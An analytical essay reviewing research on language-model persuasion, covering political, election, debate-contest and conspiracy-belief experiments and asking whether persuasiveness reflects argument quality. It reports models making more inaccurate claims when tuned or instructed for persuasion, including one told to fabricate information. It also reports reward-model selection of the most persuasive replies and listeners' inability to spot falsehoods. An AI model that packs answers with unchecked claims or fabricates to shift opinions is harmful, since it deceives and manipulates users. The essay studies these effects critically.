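# Whether the Persuasive Success of Language Models Tracks the Quality of Their Arguments

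## What persuasive success and argument quality mean, and how each is measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed what people say they believe about public policy, conspiracy theories and moral questions. In some tests they moved people further than expert human persuaders did. Persuasion researchers measure how far a message shifts opinion, while argumentation theorists ask whether it gives good grounds for its conclusion. Persuasive success and argument quality are easy to confuse because it's natural to assume that whoever changes minds must have argued well.

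A voter might rate her agreement with a lower speed limit on residential streets at 45 out of 100, then at 55 after talking with a chatbot for ten minutes. We can infer very little about the quality of the chatbot's arguments from that change alone. She may have learned something, grown tired of disagreeing, or believed a series of false statistics without checking them.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI Security Institute (a UK government research body) and others. Tens of thousands of people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models, and their attitudes moved by about ten points on average, relative to a control group.

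### How researchers measure a change of mind

In the standard experiment, each participant reads a statement, such as "The speed limit on residential streets should be 30 km/h", and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns participants to groups, so that the groups are alike on average before the treatment. One group reads a message in favour of the statement or talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. The control group reads nothing or talks with the same chatbot about something unrelated. Then everyone rates their agreement with the statement again.

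The persuasive effect is the average change in agreement that the message or conversation caused:

persuasive effect = (average change in the persuasion group) − (average change in the control group)

Suppose the persuasion group's rating rises from 45 to 57 and the control group's from 45 to 47. The effect of persuasion is ten points. The other two points would have appeared anyway, perhaps because people reconsider when they see a statement a second time. A control conversation also removes any effect of chatting with a friendly chatbot for ten minutes. But people who notice that the chatbot is arguing for something may change their second rating to please the researcher. The control doesn't remove this effect, because people in the control group have no such reason to change theirs.

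An average also hides who moved. Ten points could mean that everyone shifted by ten, or that one person in five shifted by fifty.

The more serious limit here is that the experiment compares whole conversations. Random assignment shows that the conversation caused the change, but not which part of it did. The reasons are only one part, along with the tone, the length, the number of facts, and how authoritative the listener considers the chatbot. The format also matters. Simon reports that in the British experiment, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single static messages, depending on the model.

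### Belief change, verdicts, wins and behaviour

Researchers use the word "persuasive" for at least four different outcomes, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Many studies show readers two texts and ask which is more persuasive, instead of measuring belief change as described above. This is cheaper, but readers can judge one text more persuasive without changing their own beliefs. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) uses data that separate the two. The data come from debate.org, a defunct website where two users argued in rounds and others voted. Voters answered separate questions about which side made the more convincing arguments and which side they agreed with before and after the debate. A voter could therefore say that the opponents of the death penalty argued more convincingly and still support it afterwards.

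Verdicts also vary a good deal from person to person. Across 833 political debates on the site, an individual voter's choice of the more convincing side matched the majority's in about 61 percent of votes, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking at random among "Pro", "Con" and "Tie". Debate wins usually depend on verdicts of this kind. The same debate can also have different winners under different rules, because some contests give the win to the side that most of the audience thought argued better, some to the side that gained the most supporters, and some leave the decision to a judge with a scoring sheet.

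Persuasive success can also mean changing behaviour, which is different from changing beliefs. Simon mentions a recent preprint in which chatbots did better than experienced campaigners at persuading people to give money. People can give out of politeness or guilt, though, without changing their beliefs about the charity. Simon also describes experiments during elections in the US, Canada and Poland, where conversations with an AI that backed a leading candidate shifted candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. A preference stated in a survey falls somewhere between a belief and an act, since nobody has yet cast a vote.

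Simon defines persuasion more narrowly than any of these measures do, as changing minds by giving reasons that people can inspect and reject. He distinguishes it from manipulation, which works by deceiving people. The distinction is sensible, but the 0 to 100 scale doesn't capture it, because a ten-point shift produced by deception looks the same in the data as one produced by a good explanation.

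### Four meanings of "quality"

The word "quality" is no tidier. A good argument might be one with a true conclusion, one with accurate facts, one with sound reasoning, or one that strikes readers as strong. An invented example shows how far these can separate. Someone in the fictional town of Millbrook argues:

> A 30 km/h limit on residential streets will reduce serious injuries in Millbrook. Harwick, the next town over, brought in the limit in 2021, and its serious injuries fell from ten to six the following year. And 91 percent of Harwick parents back the limit.

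Suppose the limit would reduce injuries in Millbrook, and Harwick's date and injury counts are correct. But suppose the poll actually found 61 percent of parents in favour, and Harwick closed its high street to through traffic in the same year. Readers don't know about the closure or the real poll result, and they rate the argument's strength at 80 out of 100.

| Sense of "quality" | What settles it | The Millbrook argument |
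|---|---|---|
| Truth of the conclusion | What the limit would actually do in Millbrook | True |
| Claim accuracy | Checking each factual claim against the record | Two claims out of three correct |
| Cogency | Whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | Poor |
| Perceived argument strength | Asking readers how strong it is | 80 out of 100 |

An argument is cogent if its premises deserve belief, bear on the conclusion, and together give enough support to draw it. The Millbrook argument fails the last two conditions. Parents' approval has no bearing on how many people get hurt, and a drop from ten injuries to six in one town over one year is too little support, because it could be due to chance or to the closed high street.

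Each mark can change without the others changing. Correcting the poll figure to 61 percent would make every claim accurate but leave the reasoning as weak as before. Replacing Harwick with a comparison of forty towns that adopted the limit and forty similar ones that didn't would make the argument far more cogent, though some readers might find it duller. If Millbrook's streets were so narrow that nobody drove faster than 30 anyway, the same argument would have a false conclusion.

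Cogency overlaps with claim accuracy only in requiring premises that deserve belief, and a premise can deserve belief without being true. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys the theory and finds that premises are usually required to be acceptable, meaning rationally worthy of belief for the audience. Theorists use acceptability instead of truth because the truth of a premise is often unclear. A Millbrook resident with no reason to doubt the poll can reasonably accept the 91 percent figure, even though it is false. Formal logic has a stricter standard, soundness, which requires true premises and a conclusion that follows from them necessarily. Few policy arguments could meet it, since new information can nearly always weaken them.

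The conclusion in the example is a prediction, so events can confirm or refute it. "Millbrook should adopt the limit" is harder to check, because it also depends on how much injuries matter relative to journey times, which no record can establish.

### Scoring arguments without an audience

To keep argument quality distinct from persuasive effect, researchers have to score it by other means. Computer scientists most often use a scheme from Wachsmuth and colleagues, who sorted theories of argument quality into three broad aspects.

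The logical aspect is cogency, which depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The rhetorical aspect is effectiveness, or how well the argument persuades its target audience. Its parts are the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a style appropriate to the issue, and a sensible order of presentation. The dialectical aspect is reasonableness, or how far the argument helps to resolve the disagreement. It depends on whether the audience accepts the argument as a fair contribution, whether the argument brings the discussion nearer to a conclusion, and whether it rebuts foreseeable objections.

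Effectiveness, the rhetorical aspect of quality, means persuasiveness. Averaging the logical, dialectical and rhetorical aspects into a single "quality" score therefore includes the outcome that quality was supposed to explain. To test whether persuasion follows argument quality, researchers need the logical scores, and perhaps the dialectical ones, separate from the rhetorical scores.

To test how well people can produce such scores, Wachsmuth and colleagues took 320 short texts from online debate portals, on 16 issues such as a ban on plastic water bottles, and three of them scored each text from 1 to 3 on fifteen dimensions. Agreement was modest, even though the raters were specialists who had refined their guidelines after a trial round. All three gave the same cogency score to 40 percent of the texts. On Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what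 chance would produce, even the two raters who agreed best reached only 0.44 for cogency and 0.51 for overall quality. One text in favour of the bottle ban got a 3 for effectiveness from one rater, a 2 from another and a 1 from the third. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), a later paper on the same scheme, concludes from such ratings that the task is hard even for experts and that crowdworkers do it about as well.

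Most of the texts were not very good arguments. About half had the lowest possible majority score for cogency, and only one text in the collection got the top score for rebutting counterarguments.

In the same data, scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same rater gave a text both scores, and the effectiveness score was that rater's opinion on whether the text would persuade. The study had no audience, so the correlation shows only that specialists who think well of an argument's logic also expect it to persuade. That expectation may be right, but testing it requires people's actual ratings before and after they read the argument.

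Scoring arguments by hand is slow, so researchers would like to automate it. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The benchmark had 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, with 13,952 comparisons in which a crowdworker had judged which of two arguments was better logically, rhetorically or dialectically. Only one crowdworker judged each pair. Each model judged the same pairs three times, answering "A", "B" or "Tie", and the majority answer counted.

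To get from pairs to a ranking, Ocampo and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ and sets the probability that argument *i* beats argument *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best account for all the comparisons.

The best performer, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that was given three worked examples per topic, matched the crowdworker's answer on 53 percent of pairs. That is only slightly better than giving one fixed answer every time, which matches on 46 to 48 percent, depending on the dimension. Random guessing matches on 36 percent. Ocampo and colleagues describe the model's agreement as moderate, based on a Cohen's kappa of 0.493. Kappa normally corrects for chance, so random guessing should score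 near zero. In their results it scores 0.29, and the fixed answer scores 0.41 to 0.44, so the 0.493 can't be interpreted in the usual way. The model did better on rankings. Its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.48, compared with 0.12 for the fixed answer, so it does provide some information about the human ranking, though weak.

The two strongest models agreed with each other far more than either did with the crowdworkers (the two models' rankings correlated at about 0.82), so agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. The best model matched the human judgements almost equally well on logic, rhetoric and dialectic. Ocampo and colleagues take this to mean that the three are equally hard to judge. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that the crowdworkers, the model or both base all three ratings on one general impression of a text.

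These results do not set an upper limit on how well models can rate arguments. The models tested are old and small by the standards of autumn 2026. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so the data cannot show how often a second person would have agreed with the first, and that rate might not be far above 53 percent. Checking individual factual claims is a separate task, and an easier one for a model than judging whether the reasons given are sufficient.

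### When "strong" just means "persuasive"

Psychologists have claimed since the 1980s that argument quality matters to persuasion, at least when people pay attention. According to Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are motivated and able to think about an issue examine the arguments, and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. People who are distracted or indifferent rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Many experiments have supported these predictions.

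The problem with those experiments is how researchers chose the strong arguments. They wrote messages and tested them on a sample of readers told to think carefully. They labelled messages "strong" if they prompted mostly favourable thoughts and "weak" if they prompted mostly unfavourable ones. The main experiment then found that the strong messages persuaded careful readers more than the weak ones did.

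Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, pointed out in 1990 that this result could hardly have been different. If strong arguments had failed to persuade careful readers, the researchers would have concluded that they had picked the wrong arguments. He compared the finding to the news that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried" (quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, 2002). An experiment that defines argument quality by persuasiveness cannot test whether the two differ. In 1995, O'Keefe and Sally Jackson described a wider difficulty, writing that "there is no clear general abstract characterization of what constitutes argument quality" (quoted in Rescala and colleagues).

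In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* (1995), O'Keefe noted that the psychologists' strong messages look like better arguments to anyone who reads them. Their evidence is more relevant, for example, and their sources have less to gain. He thought the most plausible hypothesis was that they persuade for this reason. But this remains a hypothesis until someone sorts the arguments by a standard that doesn't refer to their effects.

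*A Normative And Empirical Approach* reports an attempt to do that with eighteen of Petty and Cacioppo's original arguments, all in favour of a compulsory final exam for university students. Two judges assessed each argument using a fixed set of critical questions, such as whether a claimed effect has other plausible explanations. Their answers counted against the strong arguments 3 percent of the time and against the weak ones 25 percent of the time, which confirms O'Keefe's reading of the messages.

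In the second half of the study, the researchers wrote new versions of three of the arguments and planted flaws in some of them. In one argument, grades had risen at a university after it introduced the exam. In the flawed version, the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in that period, which could explain the rise just as well. The promised benefits were the same in both versions. Sixty Dutch students read one version or the other, and the flaws made no detectable difference to their attitudes, even among those who expected to sit the exam themselves. The students wrote down 302 thoughts, two of which mentioned a flaw.

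With 15 readers per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but other work supports its result. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, had already argued that the classic messages did not separate how desirable a promised consequence is from how well the argument shows that it will come about. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later varied the two separately. Texts were more persuasive when they promised more desirable consequences, but not when they gave better support for the same consequences. If that holds generally, the old finding that "strong arguments persuade" is largely about the appeal of the promised consequences and has little to do with cogency.

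According to *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, persuasion researchers still frequently choose their strong and weak arguments by pretest. Some of the "weak" arguments in published studies are about consequences that are irrelevant to the participants. To interpret any result that rests on a contrast between "strong" and "weak" arguments, readers therefore need to know who sorted the arguments and by what standard.

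### What it would take for persuasion to track quality

Persuasion tracks quality if better arguments persuade more when all else is equal, and worse ones lose.

Testing whether persuasive success tracks argument quality requires comparing a well-reasoned message with a badly reasoned one on the same subject. Suppose the well-reasoned message moves people by ten points. If the badly reasoned one moves them by nine, a ten-point shift is almost no clue to which message they heard. If it moves them by only two, the shift is a good clue.

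Holding all else equal is hard in practice, because a more capable model may write arguments that are more cogent but also longer, more fluent and fuller of facts. Across a range of models, cogency and persuasive effect would then rise together even if only the fluency or the facts affected readers. Experimenters can address this by varying one kind of quality at a time and holding the rest fixed. They can vary the truth of the conclusion by assigning the same persuader to the true side or the false side, claim accuracy by permitting or forbidding made-up facts, and cogency by planting a flaw. Perceived argument strength exists only in the reader's response, so experimenters can record it but cannot set it directly, and a high rating is no substitute for an independent score of the argument's quality.

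Some flaws might also make an argument less persuasive while others do not. O'Keefe expected this, and noted that even careful readers give a single example too much weight compared with statistics that summarise many cases, which is the flaw in the Millbrook argument. Even if persuasion failed to track argument quality, listeners would not necessarily be foolish. O'Keefe argues that trusting an apparent expert is often reasonable for someone with limited time. But when a listener defers to the speaker, her change of mind is little evidence of the argument's quality.

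A useful experiment on the voter's ten-point shift would compare two versions of the Millbrook argument, one based on Harwick and the other on the eighty towns, with the same length, tone and number of figures. If both versions move people by ten points, then whatever makes the second version a better argument did not cause the shift.

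## The number and accuracy of factual claims in political conversations

The British experiment that Simon describes also tried to find out which parts of a conversation persuade people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for 707 positions on British politics, then checked the models' factual claims. They report 76,977 participants across three studies, but this counts some people more than once, and the number of different individuals is 42,357.

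Each participant rated their agreement with a statement, explained their view in writing, and chatted with a model for two to ten turns. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Random assignment determined which model they talked to, what persuasion strategy its instructions contained, and whether it received information about the participant. In the later studies, random assignment also determined whether the model had extra training in persuasion.

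Telling a model to use more facts may also make its messages longer or more confident, and random assignment can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Counting and checking the claims

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the checkable factual claims from every message, and it found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations. A conversation's claim density, which the paper calls information density, is the number of these claims it contains. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted those above 50 as accurate.

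To test the procedure, two professional fact-checkers went through 198 of the messages by hand. Their claim counts correlated with the automated ones at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84, which is good agreement for a task of this kind. But all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show how well the procedure handles the other 18 models. The procedure could also be consistently too lenient or too strict and still correlate highly with the fact-checkers.

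Claim density and claim accuracy don't measure the quality of an argument's reasoning. The argument from eighty towns is far better than the Millbrook argument, but it might contain only one or two claims, while the Millbrook argument makes three.

### What made the models more persuasive

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Among the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build them added about 1.8 points to the persuasive effect. Commercial models showed no reliable trend. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, are thought to be the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The difference presumably comes from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

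Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training themselves. For one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, but this produced no detectable gain. For the other, they used a reward model, which scores another model's output. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

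The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3. In an earlier version of the paper, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about six points to nine, matching or exceeding the August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Post-training raised persuasive effect by as much as 51 percent.

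The model's persuasiveness also depended on which of eight sets of instructions it received. The basic version told it to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The most effective version told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, and produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic version, a gain of 27 percent. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic version. This may be because a language model was using them, since a listener could find a story or a show of sympathy less convincing from a machine.

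Personalization increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, and no method in any study added more than one point. The researchers tried three methods. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation, and the most elaborate trained the reward model on attitudes, demographics and party affiliation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the British finding that conversation is more persuasive than a static message. The British study was much larger, so its estimate probably deserves more weight.

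The most persuasive methods tended to be those that led the models to make more factual claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. The reward model also raised the number of claims made by open models, though only by about one per conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with an estimated 0.3 points more persuasive effect.

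The correlation between claim density and persuasive effect across the instructions was 0.77. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect. In a broader analysis of every randomized combination of model, training and instructions, claim density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75 percent for commercial models.

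### More claims, less accuracy

Across all conversations, most of the models' claims were accurate, with 81 percent scoring above 50 for accuracy and an average score of 77. But the models were less accurate in the conditions where they were more persuasive. When the models were told to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, it fell from 70 to 56 percent in one study and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

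| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to fabricate information, large Llama model | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones, even though persuasive effects rise as accuracy falls in the first three rows. A model can invent a statistic that suits its case exactly, but when the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. They also found no sign, in any of the three studies, that conditions with more inaccurate claims had larger effects once they took the total number of claims into account.

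So the falsehoods were more likely a by-product of making many claims, since a persuader who needs twenty-five facts rather than five will have to use some doubtful ones. Still, the fabrication test was mild. Its instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, and a change that small could hardly have affected persuasion much in either direction.

The number of accurate claims can also rise while their share falls. Twenty-five claims at 62 percent accuracy include about fifteen true ones and ten false ones, while ten claims at 78 percent include about eight true ones and two false ones. By this rough arithmetic, participants who talked with the fact-heavy GPT-4o received about twice as many true claims as other participants, and more than four times as many false ones. Whether they were better informed afterward depends on which claims they remembered and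 how much harm the false ones did.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive options. They trained a statistical model to predict which conversations would have the largest effects, then looked at the actual results of the top 500. The effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had started out opposed. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent in the average conversation. The researchers had selected the conversations for persuasiveness, and nobody had asked for falsehoods.

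### Voters in three countries

People's opinions about a policy may be easier to change than their choice between two candidates in an election, when they have heard the arguments for months. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

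More than 2,000 US adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that conversations lasting about six minutes shifted these preferences by up to nearly four points. That is well below the ten points typical of the British policy experiments.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The next table compares people who heard the case for a candidate with people who heard the case for the rival.

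| Country | Candidate | Increase in the share who would vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| US | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures look larger than those from a comparison with a neutral conversation would, because each combines the shift towards a candidate in one group with the shift away from that candidate in the other. From before the conversation to after it, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who heard the case for her, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among people who heard the case for him.

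In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the models not to use facts or evidence. If facts drive persuasion, those models should have done worse. The model arguing for Poilievre did, raising his share of the vote by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not. But the ban made no significant difference to votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Lin and colleagues conclude from their wider analysis that the models persuade mainly with relevant facts and evidence, but on vote choice the direct test supports that conclusion for only one of the four candidates. The other comparisons may have been too imprecise to detect a moderate difference.

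In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the political right, despite instructions to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". A model that has learned a larger amount of reliable material favouring one candidate will argue for the other with worse material, even if nobody intends it.

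The models arguing for right-leaning candidates were less accurate but not consistently less persuasive. They had the larger effect in Canada and the smaller one in the US and Poland. Because the candidates and voters differed between countries, this is only weak evidence about whether accuracy matters. It does show that a model can make less accurate claims than its opponent and still win over about as many people.

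### Contests with expert human persuaders

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, language models should have an advantage over any human, because nobody can type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 conversations across four experiments. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang had found that earlier AI systems were no more persuasive than humans on average. The new experiments used much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told them to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British study.

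The human persuaders were also skilled. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions that everyone would argue for, had three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performer would win £1,000. Another group of persuaders had come through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The participants they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a language model.

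| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI was more persuasive on average than every group of human persuaders. In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, no individual persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

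Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

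An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one condition, the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater would and keep its messages about as short. Its number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (an estimated 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7).

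This is the best evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write. It rules out the idea that these models have some special insight into people that works at any length. But a 50-word message has less room not only for facts, but also for explaining, answering an objection, or connecting a fact to the conclusion. The slower pace also gave listeners more time to think of counterarguments. Listeners rated the constrained AI's arguments about 12 points weaker. The arguments may really have been worse, but listeners' ratings can't show whether they were, and nobody scored the arguments for cogency.

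The number of claims also doesn't explain the debaters' results well. Their 54 percent increase amounted to about 1.6 claims, which implies that they went from roughly three claims per conversation to between four and five, yet they tied with an AI that made twelve. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they did something else that the count doesn't capture. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who had relied on facts, which is some evidence against a more personal style as the explanation.

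Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared Claude with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. After talking with one or the other, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude raised donations by an average of 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, because they had earlier found that conversations dense with information are effective at changing attitudes but less effective at getting people to take political action. The effect of many factual claims on stated opinions may therefore not extend to behaviour.

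### How long the change lasted

A month after the first British experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. About a third remained in the US voter experiment, according to the peer-review file that *Nature* published with the paper.

Most of the effect disappears over a longer period. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted people five to ten months after their conversations in the contests over policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The conversations had no lasting effect on donations.

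The 1.9 points are small, but they are some evidence against the objection that people raised their ratings only to please the researchers, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so ten months later. Part of the original shift may still have been politeness, which would fade first.

Psychologists also expect opinions that people have thought through to last longer than opinions picked up from a superficial cue. If the AI had merely overwhelmed its listeners, its effect might have faded faster than the humans' did. The AI kept 14 percent of its effect and the humans kept 5 percent, but this comparison is very uncertain because the human effect was so close to zero.

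### Evidence or sheer volume

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that the two December 2025 studies are good news for human rationality. He writes that models persuade as anyone does, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that they have no magic words that unlock people's minds. The psychological techniques that campaigners worry about were less persuasive than a list of relevant facts. David Rand, a co-author of both studies, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

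People may instead respond to the amount of information, with little idea of how good it is. A long list of facts may look like a strong case to someone who never examines them. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people can use the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging a case. Alternatively, there may be too many claims to check. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation, the median length in the contests, is one every 23 seconds.

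Much of the evidence for Stafford's view fits both accounts. Instructing a model to use facts improves its evidence but also increases the number of claims it makes. Barring facts, as Lin and colleagues did in Canada, removes both. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among the better informed (5.4 points). This could be because they had more to learn or because they were less able to spot mistakes.

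Evidence about accuracy is more useful here, because people who weigh evidence should respond more to true claims than to false ones, at least when they can tell the difference. In the contests with experts, listeners mostly couldn't tell. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners felt they had learned a lot just as often with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The reverse of Rand's remark also held, since inaccurate claims were associated with about the same persuasive effect as accurate ones.

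Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on the number of claims made, whether or not they are accurate. They compared 13 conditions, including laypeople, elite debaters and various AI models. The number of claims predicted persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89, meaning that it accounted for 89 percent of the variation between conditions. The R² for the number of accurate claims was 0.75.

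This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only thirteen points, one or two unusual conditions could produce most of the difference between 0.89 and 0.75. Sorting claims into accurate and inaccurate also adds errors that counting them doesn't, and those errors would make the second figure lower even if only accurate claims persuaded listeners.

A high R² also doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The conditions with more claims also had different persuaders, who wrote at different lengths and speeds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues checked the most obvious alternative, length, and found that persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. They acknowledge that their data can't show why. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely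 to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or the length of the list might itself impress people.

A longer list of claims may persuade more people because it is more likely to include one that matters to each of them. This possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, since it fits neither the hopeful account nor the gloomy one. A parent might not care about a chatbot's first ten facts on speed limits, then change her mind because the eleventh is about children walking to school. She would be responding to a reason, perhaps a good one, but the researcher would see only that more claims produced more persuasion.

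It can also be rational for listeners to believe claims they can't check. If about four in five of a chatbot's claims are true, someone with ten minutes and no particular expertise can sensibly believe most of what it says. Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable, which would limit the damage. But they first have to find out that they were misled, and the correlation of 0.05 suggests that they won't find out from the conversation itself.

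Even if every claim were accurate, the selection would be one-sided, because the models chose facts to support an assigned position. For many topics in the first British experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o write two left-leaning positions and two right-leaning ones, and the models argued for whichever they received. A listener who learns 25 facts in favour of a policy still doesn't know how many the same model would have produced against it.

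## Arguing for true and for false conclusions about conspiracy theories

The British and election experiments couldn't test whether being right helps a persuader, because for most political positions nobody can look up the right answer. Conspiracy theories are better suited to that test. The Moon landing either happened or was faked, for example, and the evidence on most popular theories is lopsided. Researchers can have the same language model argue for such a theory with some people and against it with others, then compare how far each group's beliefs shift.

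The first large experiments only tried arguing against.

### Talking believers out of a theory

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers then gave the model the participant's reasons and told it to talk them out of the theory. The two exchanged messages for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about firefighters, American healthcare, or whether cats are better than dogs.

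In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. In the first, 27 percent of the people who heard the counterarguments ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Their belief had not significantly recovered after ten days or two months. The political conversations lost more than half of their effect within a month. Perhaps someone who learns that a piece of evidence was wrong has little reason to return to it, while news and friends keep influencing opinions about policy.

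A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. The large persuasive effect therefore came with accurate claims and a true conclusion, but the experiment can't show whether they caused it.

The exact figures should be read with some caution. In 2026 *Science* published a warning about the paper, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described them, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the three researchers released corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The accompanying abstract still gives a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that remained two months later.

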